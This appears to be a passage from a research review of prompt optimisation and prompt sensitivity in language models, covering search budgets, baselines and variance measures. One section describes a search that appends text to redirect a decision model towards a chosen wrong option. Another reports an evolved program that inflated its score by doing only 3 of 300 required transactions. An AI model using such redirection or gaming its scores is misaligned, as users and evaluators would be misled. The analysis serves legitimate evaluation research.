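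Feedback can also reveal how the scoring works. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, report that GEPA raised GPT-6's score on a financial-analysis task by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the two scores they print differ by 0.19. They attribute about 0.035 of the gain to scoring rules that GEPA worked out from the feedback. Blind generation would have had little chance of finding those rules, but this part of the gain doesn't reflect better analysis.

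Comparisons like these are still rare. Yang and Shi cite their own audit of 27 systems that use language models to improve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None of the 27 had been compared with a random search on an equal budget.

### How the answer changes with the budget

A search can't use feedback until it has some, so a short comparison may show no benefit. In *JevOut*, for example, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied decision models, which return a probability for each of several options. They looked for added text that would make a model switch from the correct option to a particular wrong one. On one model, Jev, they compared feedback-guided search with independent generation, in which each attempt used no earlier results, on the same 508 decisions.

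| Limit on calls per decision | Independent generation | Feedback-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 201 redirected | 205 redirected |
| 32 | 225 | 261 |
| 48 | 237 | 291 |
| 64 | 244 | 312 |

At 16 calls the two methods were almost equal, as expected, because the guided search's first 16 attempts had no earlier results to learn from. At 64 calls, the guided search redirected 61.4% of the decisions and independent generation 48.0%. The guided search redirected 75 decisions that independent generation didn't, and missed only seven that independent generation redirected, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

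But the guided search also read the option probabilities, which goes beyond output-only access. It could therefore detect that an attempt had moved the model towards the wrong option before the model's choice changed. Xu and colleagues measured how much this helped on 140 of the decisions. Guidance from probabilities redirected 63.6% of them, while guidance from the chosen option alone redirected 56.4%, a gap of 7.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 12.9). At 16 calls, the gap was only 0.7 points.

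The 140 decisions came equally from seven datasets. With the datasets weighted equally in the full experiment, independent generation succeeded about 49% of the time, so guidance from the chosen option alone probably kept around half of the search's advantage. Feedback may not explain even that half, because the guided search could combine several additions, while independent generation made only one at a time.

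Research on program search, where a language model writes and improves code, shows the same dependence on budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found a task on which the strategy that looked worst with one starting point was the best with forty. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs for managing mobile networks. Evolution kept improving up to the limit of 64 programs, while independent samples gained little after the first few. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), by contrast, at least one of two simple baselines matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system under the same budget in every setting. One of those baselines builds on earlier attempts, so the result doesn't purely favor random sampling.

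#### Counting candidates or counting cost

Two methods can try the same number of candidates but use very different numbers of tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved and colleagues examined 600 program-search runs with GPT-5 mini. Generating one evolved program used as many tokens as about six independent samples, because the model's input included the current program and some earlier ones.

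When evolution and independent sampling used the same number of tokens, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and 23% to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem. The token limit somewhat favoured independent sampling, since evolution was still improving when the comparison ended. Oved and colleagues also checked the winning programs and found that one had scored about five times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions it was supposed to handle. After they excluded such programs, the lead of the method that produced it fell to 2% on that task.

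In prompt search, writing candidates takes far fewer tokens than testing them. Yang and Shi found that GEPA spent only 2% to 15% of its tokens on writing and revising prompts. Giving both methods the same number of calls to the target model therefore comes closer to equalizing their token use than it does in program search. The remaining difference comes mostly from prompt length, because the target model reads the whole prompt on every call. On HotpotQA, GEPA's final prompt had 2,105 tokens, while Chen's blind generation produced one with 591.

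## Does searching beat a well-written prompt for the task?

For people who plan to use the result, a search is worth running only if it beats the prompt they would otherwise have used. They would have written an instruction, looked at the mistakes, and perhaps asked a language model to improve it. Beating random prompts shows that a search learned something from its scores, but not that it beats a prompt written this way. Many studies don't make this comparison, because they measure improvement over a starting prompt of one short sentence.

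### A ladder of task-aware baselines

Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer requests. Its options run roughly from the least work to the most:

1. A direct instruction states the goal: "Sort this request into billing, delivery or returns."
2. A careful human prompt adds what a new employee would need to know, for example that a refund for a late parcel counts as delivery, and specifies the output format.
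3. A single rewrite comes from a strong language model. It reads the prompt, and perhaps a record of the target model's mistakes, and writes one new version without scoring any alternatives.
4. Worked examples are requests with their correct labels, placed in the prompt. They can stay the same for every question, or a program can look up the ones most similar to each new request.
5. A full task-aware optimiser, such as GEPA or PromptWizard, runs a search with open knowledge of the task.

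Revising a prompt doesn't always improve it. When Melcer and colleagues asked a model to improve a prompt without showing it any questions, accuracy rose on two tasks and seemed to fall on the third.

Someone who claims a found prompt is useful needs to compare it with the best of the first four options on new questions. The people or models writing the comparison prompts need the same information the search had. In Yang and Shi's request-routing task, for instance, anyone who knew the six queues could have typed their names into the prompt, so the search's large gain there is little evidence of whether searching beats writing.

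The evidence needed depends on the claim. A new optimiser has to beat existing ones with the same budget and starting prompt. Showing that a frozen model can do the task requires only one prompt that works on new questions.

The claim that a prompt can steer a behaviour without naming it doesn't require beating a direct command. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be how often the behaviour occurs under random unrelated prompts, *r*<sub>cmd</sub> how often it occurs under a well-written command, and *r*<sub>found</sub> how often it occurs under the found prompt. The found prompt then achieves this share of the steering that a command can achieve:

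$$\frac{r_{\text{found}} - r_0}{r_{\text{cmd}} - r_0}$$

If a model picks option A 25% of the time under unrelated prompts, 95% when told to, and 60% under the found prompt, the found prompt's share of the command's effect is one half. It would be a poor choice for anyone who just wanted option A, but it still steers the model, as long as it doesn't contain a disguised command. Comparing prompts with the command also helps explain failures. Qwen3.5-27B usually gave prime numbers when told to but not under spurious prompts, so the model could follow the rule but the spurious prompts didn't convey it.

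### One rewrite instead of a search

A strong model can sometimes match a whole search with a single rewrite, if it sees enough of the target model's mistakes. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of task. For each kind, they gave Claude Sonnet 5 a file of GPT-5.4-mini's attempts at 35 to 50 tasks. Claude ran as a coding agent that could write and run programs. They asked it in one paragraph to analyse the attempts however it liked and write a file of rules, which became the new system prompt. Claude had no validation set and never tested a prompt on the target model.

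The agent usually began by counting things across all the attempts, then read the attempts that looked informative. In one file it found 284 calls to a lookup tool, 123 of them exact duplicates. In the telecom file, it found that no attempt included a payment, although some customers' problems required one. An action missing from every attempt would be hard to detect with a search that shows its generator a few errors at a time.

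The searches in the comparison were GEPA and SkillOpt, which keeps an edit only if it improves the validation score. The table shows the better search's score on each benchmark, first with the same data as the coding agent and then with a separate validation set as well. The last column shows the starting prompt's score with the target model's reasoning turned on, which was off everywhere else.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | One rewrite | Best search, same data | Best search, extra validation set | Starting prompt, reasoning on |
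|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 56.7% | 83.3% | 74.0% | not run separately | 71.3% |
| Retail customer service | 32.5% | 40.0% | 39.2% | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| Telecom customer service | 19.2% | 39.2% | 25.8% | 44.2% | 45.0% |
| Editing spreadsheets | 39.3% | 51.3% | 60.7% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

With the same data, the rewrite improved on the starting prompt by 16.6 points on average, GEPA by 10.9 and SkillOpt by 5.3. Singh and colleagues averaged the scores of three rewrites per benchmark instead of picking the best, so selection didn't inflate the result. But each test set had only 40 or 50 tasks, for a standard error of about 7 points, so the lead of less than a point on retail is too small to distinguish from chance.

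The searches were also small. GEPA had 120 evaluations, enough to score the starting prompt and about one revision on the full pool of 50 tasks. Doubling the budget on telecom returned exactly the same prompt, so a short search wasn't the only problem there. When the searches had an extra validation set, one of them beat the rewrite on all three benchmarks where Singh and colleagues compared them this way, although the paper's abstract lists two wins out of four for the rewrite. The extra accuracy could be expensive, since SkillOpt's telecom search cost about $75 and each rewrite cost about $1.60.

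Turning on reasoning without changing the prompt improved the average by about 16 points, as much as the rewrite did. It used roughly three to five times as many output tokens. The reasoning scores come from an earlier round of experiments, so the comparison is approximate. Singh and colleagues don't report results for the rules and reasoning combined. They also didn't test a careful human prompt, so their results show that one well-informed rewrite can compete with a small search, but not that either beats an expert's prompt.

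### Worked examples

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, started from more careful prompts, which specified the allowed answers for each task. They tested GPT-4o-mini on six datasets, with 200 questions from each:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Careful prompt alone | 74.5% |
| The same prompt with 100 to 300 fixed examples | 76.9% to 77.8% |
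| The same prompt with the five most similar examples | 75.8% to 78.3% |
| Prompt optimiser | 74.0% to 74.3% |

The optimiser, modelled on PE2, revised the prompt after seeing wrong answers. The revised prompt gave three to six fewer correct answers out of 1,200 than the careful prompt. The best setup with retrieved examples gave 46 more than the careful prompt.

Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best setup on any dataset tested. But both setups often used examples, so examples could still be better than instructions. On elementary mathematics, for instance, the top two both retrieved similar examples and scored 66.0% and 65.5%, while the careful prompt scored 54.5%. The 11.5-point gap between the best setup and the careful prompt is about 2.4 standard errors, even if their sampling errors are independent. It is the largest of six such gaps,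 though, so the evidence for examples is good but not conclusive.

The optimiser had several disadvantages. It ran for only three rounds, and GPT-4o-mini both wrote the revisions and answered the questions. It also had to preserve the output format, which for mathematics allowed only the letter of the chosen option. No revision could therefore tell the model to write out its reasoning first, although doing so nearly doubled GPT-4o's accuracy in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. A carefully written prompt can set a strict format that makes answers easier for a program to score but less accurate, and a search that has to keep the format can't fix this.

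### Many searches find nothing better

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. The target model receives a chess position and a list of legal moves, and has to find every correct move in a puzzle. All searches started from the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The researchers used 559 puzzles for the searches and another 559 for testing.

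They ran each of six optimisers three times on each of eight target models. One optimiser couldn't run on Jev, the decision model, which leaves 141 runs. The simplest optimiser, BootstrapFewShot, serves as a baseline. It leaves the instruction unchanged and adds worked examples, which are puzzles the target model has already solved.

| Target model | Output tokens per call | Starting prompt | Worked examples | Best of the six |
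|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Jev 1.13 | n/a | 7.3% | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 32.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | 23.2% | 31.7% (prompt unchanged) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9% | 28.9% | 32.7% |

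Four of the models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Of the 47 combinations of model and optimiser, 14 passed the significance test, compared with about two expected by chance. In four combinations, all three runs returned the original prompt.

The values in the last column are slightly too high because each uses the best of six test scores. If the three-run averages have a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is typical here, the best of six equally good prompts would look 0.7 points better than it is. That is about the size of the gains on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Muse Spark.

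The only large gain was 7.6 points, on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and worked examples alone provided 6.1 of those points. The winning optimiser, SIMBA, can add examples and advice, but examples made up 78% of the text in its prompts for this model. Someone who pasted in a few solved puzzles would have got most of the benefit. On GPT-5.6 Luna, adding worked examples lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, so they need testing too.

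Neither of the two models that wrote long responses improved significantly, while four of the other six did. Models that reason at length may already do what a better prompt would ask for, but two models are too few to tell.

Lesort and colleagues deliberately chose a minimal starting prompt and state that they aren't testing whether optimisers beat the strongest manual prompts. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write the new prompts. Given the one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash itself solved 55.4% of the puzzles, far more than any target model did after optimisation, though it cost about 54 times as much per call as Flash Lite.

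Searching can also make a prompt worse. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 49% of 72 searches on Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a prompt that scored below the unoptimised one, and the failure rate on Amazon Nova Lite was even higher. The 72 searches include 18 on HelpSteer2, where all six methods helped on average. If all 18 improved the prompt, about 35 of the other 54 made it worse.

### Do stronger models gain less?

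Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* that searching helps less as models grow. They ran EvoPrompt, ProTeGi and a third method, BPO, on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The four tasks were classifying film reviews, classifying news, summarising chats and simplifying sentences. Average improvements ranged from 0.8% to 2.8%. These are relative figures, so a rise from 50% to 51% accuracy would count as 2%.

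They then ran EvoPrompt on Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. On film reviews, the relative improvement was 12% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 5.9% for the one with 72 billion, compared with 1.1% for DeepSeek V3. A possible reason comes from the news task, where the starting prompt asked for "the category of the text" and the searches on all four Qwen sizes added that the text was a news article. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the smaller models benefited from this hint, while the larger ones could work it out for themselves.

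The gains on the two largest models are too small to measure with 500 test questions. On film reviews, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 56.0% to between 56.4% and 56.6%, a gain of two or three correct answers. Gemini's starting score on the same task varied by two points across the three experiments, more than three times its largest gain. The results are good evidence that these searches achieved little on large models, but weak evidence for a precise trend. Qwen and DeepSeek also belong to different model families, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models.

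In newer results, the gain from searching doesn't simply rise or fall with model size. In the chess experiments, the weakest model gained almost nothing and the third strongest gained the most. GEPA raised the small Qwen3-8B from 51.1% to 62.5% on average over Chen's six benchmarks, a gain of 11.4 points, and the stronger GPT-4.1 mini gained 10.9. On HotpotQA, which rewards very short answers, GPT-4.1 mini gained more than Qwen3-8B, 28.9 points to 23.0. Being able to solve harder problems doesn't show a model how a benchmark's answers should be phrased.

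Yang and Li provide a rare comparison with a hand-written prompt on a frontier model. On their financial-analysis task, the prompt found by GEPA beat the hand-written one on GPT-6 but not on Qwen3.8-flash. Qwen3.8-flash scored about 0.67 with the starting prompt, the hand-written prompt and GEPA's prompt. GPT-6 scored 0.69 with the starting prompt, 0.70 with the hand-written one, and 0.84 in one evaluation and 0.89 in another with GEPA's. The test had only 20 examples, and part of the gain came from learning the scoring rules.

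A newer model can also make techniques built around an older one unnecessary. *What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared single prompts with 35 software-engineering techniques from a 2026 conference, many of which used several agents or rounds of testing. For each technique, a language model read the paper describing it and wrote one prompt that described the task and included at least one worked example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did the task with that prompt and no tools. The prompt did better than the original technique in 13 cases, did worse in 13 and had mixed results in nine.

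This wasn't a test of prompt search, and it changed both the prompting method and the model. The original techniques mostly ran on older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o, so the wins could come entirely from the newer model. Running the old techniques on Sonnet 4.6 would show how much they still add. Salsabil and colleagues also wrote two versions of each prompt and compared the better result with the original, which slightly favours the single prompt.

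The single prompt beat all three techniques that generated many solutions and chose among them, but it lost to four of the five built on specialised rules or procedures for one domain. One of these four translates English requirements into formal logic, using rules learned from each dataset's correct answers, and it scored 82% to the single prompt's 61%. The other version of each prompt also described the original technique's steps, which made it 80% longer on average. It did better in 12 cases and worse in 14, so describing the steps gave no consistent benefit.

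### When a search gains a lot

Large gains usually come from information that the target model needs and can't infer, such as a list of labels, an unusual rule for borderline cases, or a required answer format. The measured gain will be much smaller if the comparison prompt already contains that information. Weaker models can benefit from more obvious hints, such as a statement that the text is a news article.

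The starting prompt also partly limits what a search can achieve. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, tuned a basic prompt and a more carefully designed one on two models. Tuning never raised the basic prompt above about 41 to 45 points. The designed prompt scored 47.9 on one model and 55.2 on the other before any tuning, and about 71 to 73 afterwards. Writing a better starting prompt therefore gained more than tuning a poor one, though tuning the better prompt still helped. *MAGE* (2026) similarly reports that, with only 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every tested optimiser that learns from written feedback.

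A search can add little when the model already scores near the maximum. The mathematics tasks in Gong and Wen's study started at 97% on average, so a perfect prompt could add only three points. A search also can't easily supply knowledge that neither the generator nor the training questions contain. On 190 graduate-level science questions, Yang and Li's reflective search ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt.

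Even when there is room to improve, the candidates may be too similar for a search to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues split the variation in scores into two parts. Suppose *N* prompts have true success rates *p<sub>n</sub>* on one question, with average *p̄*, and the target model answers *M* times under each. The expected variance of the observed scores is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\frac{v}{M} + \tau^2$$

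Here *v* is the average of *p<sub>n</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*) over the prompts and measures chance variation in the model's answers. τ² is the average of (*p<sub>n</sub>* − *p̄*)² and measures real differences between prompts. On IFBench, the instruction-following benchmark, τ² was much larger than *v*. On AIME, the mathematics competition, most of the variation came from chance, which helps explain why the searches improved scores on IFBench but not on AIME.

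Collecting more answers reduces the effect of luck, but adding more questions can also shrink the real differences between prompts. For example, one prompt might solve an algebra problem 80% of the time and a geometry problem 40% of the time, while another does the reverse. The prompts differ by 40 points on each problem, but both average 60%, so a search can't rank them by average score. Gao and colleagues found this kind of cancellation on AIME, where different problems favoured different prompts. Training on the two AIME problems whose scores varied most between prompts produced a prompt that also helped on other reasoning benchmarks.

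## What does a found prompt say about a model's sensitivity to wording?

A prompt search looks for one unusually effective prompt, so its result shows how much wording can change a model's score, but not how much it usually does. If a search finds an odd instruction that raises accuracy by nine points, half of all rewordings might do the same, or only one in ten thousand. To find out, a researcher has to choose a population of prompts, draw some at random and look at the whole distribution of their scores.

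A model's measured sensitivity to wording depends on the population of prompts tested. A model may be stable across GPT-4o's rewordings of one instruction and erratic across the instructions that users typed last month, or the reverse. A search doesn't sample from either population. It concentrates on prompts similar to those that scored well, so the share of its candidates that work is not an estimate of how common such prompts are.

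### Two models with the same best prompt

Imagine testing two models with the same ten prompts, drawn at random from some population. These are their true accuracies in percent, from lowest to highest:

| Model | Accuracy under the ten prompts |
|---|---|
| A | 76, 77, 78, 78, 79, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82 |
| B | 42, 50, 54, 57, 60, 61, 64, 68, 72, 82 |

The same prompt is best for both models, and a search that found it would yield 82% for each. Three measures show how the models differ.

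The *spread* is the best accuracy minus the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i A(p_i) - \min_i A(p_i)$$

It is 6 points for model A and 40 for model B.

A *quantile* describes a chosen place in the distribution. If *F*(*x*) is the share of prompts with accuracy of at most *x*, then

$$Q(q) = \min\{x : F(x) \ge q\}$$

The median, *Q*(0.5), is 79% for A and 60% for B. The 20th percentile, *Q*(0.2), is 77% for A and 50% for B, so a randomly chosen prompt has a one-in-five chance of scoring 50% or less on model B.

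The third measure splits the variance of single answers. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_p[A(p)]}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[A(p)(1-A(p))]}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

The variance between prompts is 0.0003 for A and 0.0117 for B, or 0.2% and 4.9% of the total. Even for B, most of the variance comes from differences in question difficulty and from the model's randomness. The standard deviation between prompts is easier to interpret. It is 1.7 percentage points for A and 10.8 for B, so prompts can differ widely even when they account for a small share of the variance.

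Researchers see only estimated accuracies, which vary more between prompts than the true accuracies do. If each prompt is tested on a separate set of 100 questions and scores around 60%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If the observed standard deviation were 5.5 points, the true accuracies would have a standard deviation of only √(5.5² − 4.9²), or about 2.5 points.

### Spread across formats

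Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much formatting alone changes accuracy. They varied separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. On one task, which asks what type of stereotype a passage contains, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

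That example is extreme. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points across several models, though a few tasks exceeded 70. The study's tool, FormatSpread, is itself a search that treats formats as the arms of a bandit and uses half its budget to look for the best format and half for the worst. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

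The spread between the best and worst formats' accuracy can grow but not shrink as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of formats. Selection also inflates the spread at both ends, because the best format's measured accuracy tends to be too high and the worst format's too low. If ten formats all had a true accuracy of 60% and were tested on the same 1,000 questions, the spread would average about 3.4 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between any two formats' results on a question.

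A found prompt gives a lower bound on spread, the gap between a model's best and worst scores across a set of prompts. In one study that capped the model's output, Qwen3.5-27B scored about nine points higher on GSM8K with spurious prompts than with a step-by-step instruction. Under that cap, its spread is at least that large over any set containing both kinds of prompt. It remains unknown how many other prompts would do as well.

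Good formats are also hard to find by making small changes. Sclar and colleagues changed a prompt's format twice, one element at a time, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did about a third of the time, as often as it would if the three accuracies came in random order. So when one change helped, there was no reason to expect the next to help too.

### Typical users and expert users

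Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, propose reporting quantiles of a model's scores across prompts instead of a single score. They interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as a poor result that an inexperienced user might get.

Measuring performance quantiles across prompt templates directly takes many calls. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing 100 templates on all of them takes 1.4 million calls. PromptEval tests a small, balanced selection of template-question pairs and predicts the rest. Its simplest version uses the same formula as POES, which gives each prompt an ability and each question a difficulty. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles across 100 templates with as many calls as it takes to test two templates in full. The median often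 needed only 200 calls, while the 5% and 95% quantiles needed more. A search instead concentrates its calls near the top of the distribution, so it gives more information about the top than the middle.

Polo and colleagues also tested 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Averaged over the 57 subjects, the spreads were fairly small, and Llama 3 70B Instruct ranked first with every template. Within single subjects, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. Templates that helped in one subject hurt in another, so much of the effect cancelled out in the overall average. The best templates also differed between models, so a prompt found on one model may not work as well on another.

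### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Two prompts can both score 70% by getting different questions right. Accuracy then shows no sensitivity at all, although a user who switched prompts would see many answers change. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, therefore measure sensitivity question by question. For question *i* and *n* prompts, let *Y<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the model answers correctly under prompt *j*. Their score is the share of prompt pairs that disagree:

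$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k}|Y_{ij}-Y_{ik}|}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2n}{n-1}\,q_i(1-q_i)$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of prompts under which the answer is right. If 9 of 12 prompts give a correct answer, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree and *S<sub>i</sub>* is 0.41. The average over all questions is the PromptSensiScore, and Zhuo and colleagues generally count a model as robust if it is below 0.1.

In tests of eight open models with 12 prompts on four datasets, Llama 3 70B Instruct was the most robust, but model size predicted robustness poorly overall. Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had similar scores, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters came just behind the Llama model. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity noticeably, and further examples helped less.

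Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use the same quantity *q<sub>i</sub>* to split the variance by question:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(q_i)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[q_i(1-q_i)]}_{\text{changes of wording}}$$

The second term is slightly less than half the PromptSensiScore. It made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are not comparable with the 4.9% for model B above, because they also include changes that cancel out across questions. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so the second term also includes any randomness in a model's answers, and they treat it as an upper bound on sensitivity.

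Their variants also altered the text of the questions, sometimes with typos or missing words, rather than only rewording an instruction. For each type of change, the table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, under the worst variant, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
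| Padding with special characters | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

In tests by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrasing the prompt had little effect except on GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Of the changes they tested, paraphrasing is the closest to what most prompt searches do. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers note that a model may process another model's tidy wording more easily than a person's.

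### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A model might answer "B" under one prompt and write out the text of option B under another. A program that accepts only the letter will mark the second answer wrong. Many studies score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, without reading the answer it writes.

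Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They scored the answers on most benchmarks twice, once with the usual rules and once with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual rules. The standard deviation was 28 points under those rules and 0.5 points with the judge.

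The table shows how closely the rankings of models agreed across templates, where 1 means perfect agreement. For the last column, people judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, usual scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
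| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The usual scoring was already stable on MATH, where the scoring program recognises different ways of writing the same expression. This suggests that the problem is rigid matching rather than the use of a program.

There is strong evidence that average accuracy is more stable than earlier studies suggested, but many individual answers still depend on the template. On 48% of the GPQA questions, at least one template changed whether Gemma 2 was right, and over all six benchmarks the figure was 27%. The models ran without random sampling, so random token choice doesn't explain this. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take the last column as further evidence that templates hardly matter.

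The argument does weaken some of the best-known results. Part of the spread that Sclar and colleagues measured may come from scoring, because they scored most models by comparing probabilities and GPT-3.5 by matching the start of its answer.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that many studies also overstate sensitivity by using prompts that never state the task or the allowed answers. With ten such prompts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.6% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. With ten prompts that gave proper instructions, it averaged 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On a news-classification task, however, proper instructions lowered accuracy in this kind of test.

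Nobody seems to have replied directly to Hua and colleagues, and newer results are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models weigh protecting a living being against other outcomes, found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices after rewording 262 prompts. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of open-ended outputs, found that rankings under six wordings agreed only moderately even though it uses judges, with a median correlation of 0.75 and a low of 0.58.

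Judge models also need prompts, so their judgments can depend on wording too. When Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its judging instructions, the ranking of four similar models changed under 36% of them. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, which made its task easier, and switching to a different judge model barely changed their ARC-Challenge results.

### Which prompts and which models

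Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separated the effect of prompts from that of randomness by running every prompt many times. They asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs for each combination. For model *m*, prompt *p* and run *r*, they modelled the result as

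$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr}$$

where μ is the overall mean and the other terms are the effects of the model, the prompt, their particular pairing and the individual run. The variance divides up as follows:

| Source | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Pairing of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
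| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt's 36.4% share depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. Five of the ten used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet, and some of these raised originality a lot. Four were minor variations in phrasing, formatting, order or typos, and these scored about the same as the original. With only the minor variations, the prompt's share would probably have been far smaller. The number of ideas varied so much between runs that anyone comparing two prompts with one run each could easily mistake luck for an effect of wording.

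The kind of rewording also matters. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Replacing single words rarely changed an answer, but asking whether a finding was absent instead of present, or the reverse, changed 25% to 35% of answers even though the meaning stayed the same. The overall rate of changed answers differed elevenfold between models.

Sensitivity can also be low on most tasks and extreme on a few. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied six embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search and clustering. They had language models write about 40 short instructions for each of 11 datasets, then calculated the coefficient of variation of the scores, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Each model's median coefficient was between 2% and 6%, but for some models on some datasets it reached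 30% to 45%. For an average score of 60, a coefficient of 4% means a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and one of 40% means 24 points.

Even modest sensitivity can distort comparisons between models. In the same study, bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instruction for each dataset and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six models could come first if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst. It is therefore unfair to compare one model using an optimised prompt with another using a default prompt.

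Evidence on model size is mixed. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that sensitivity was lower in larger models within the same series, in models trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than models without that design. The study measured how combinations of words affect the probability of the correct answer. These effects often changed a lot even when the model's answer stayed the same, so comparing only answers would miss them. By Zhuo and colleagues' output-based measure, sensitivity did not decline steadily with size in the Qwen1.5 series.

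*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a partial explanation of sensitivity to wording, based on models with up to 4 billion parameters. When these models process two prompts with the same meaning, their internal vectors for the prompts move further apart from layer to layer. Forcing the vectors to match at one layer reduced the sensitivity, which is good evidence that the separation helps cause it.

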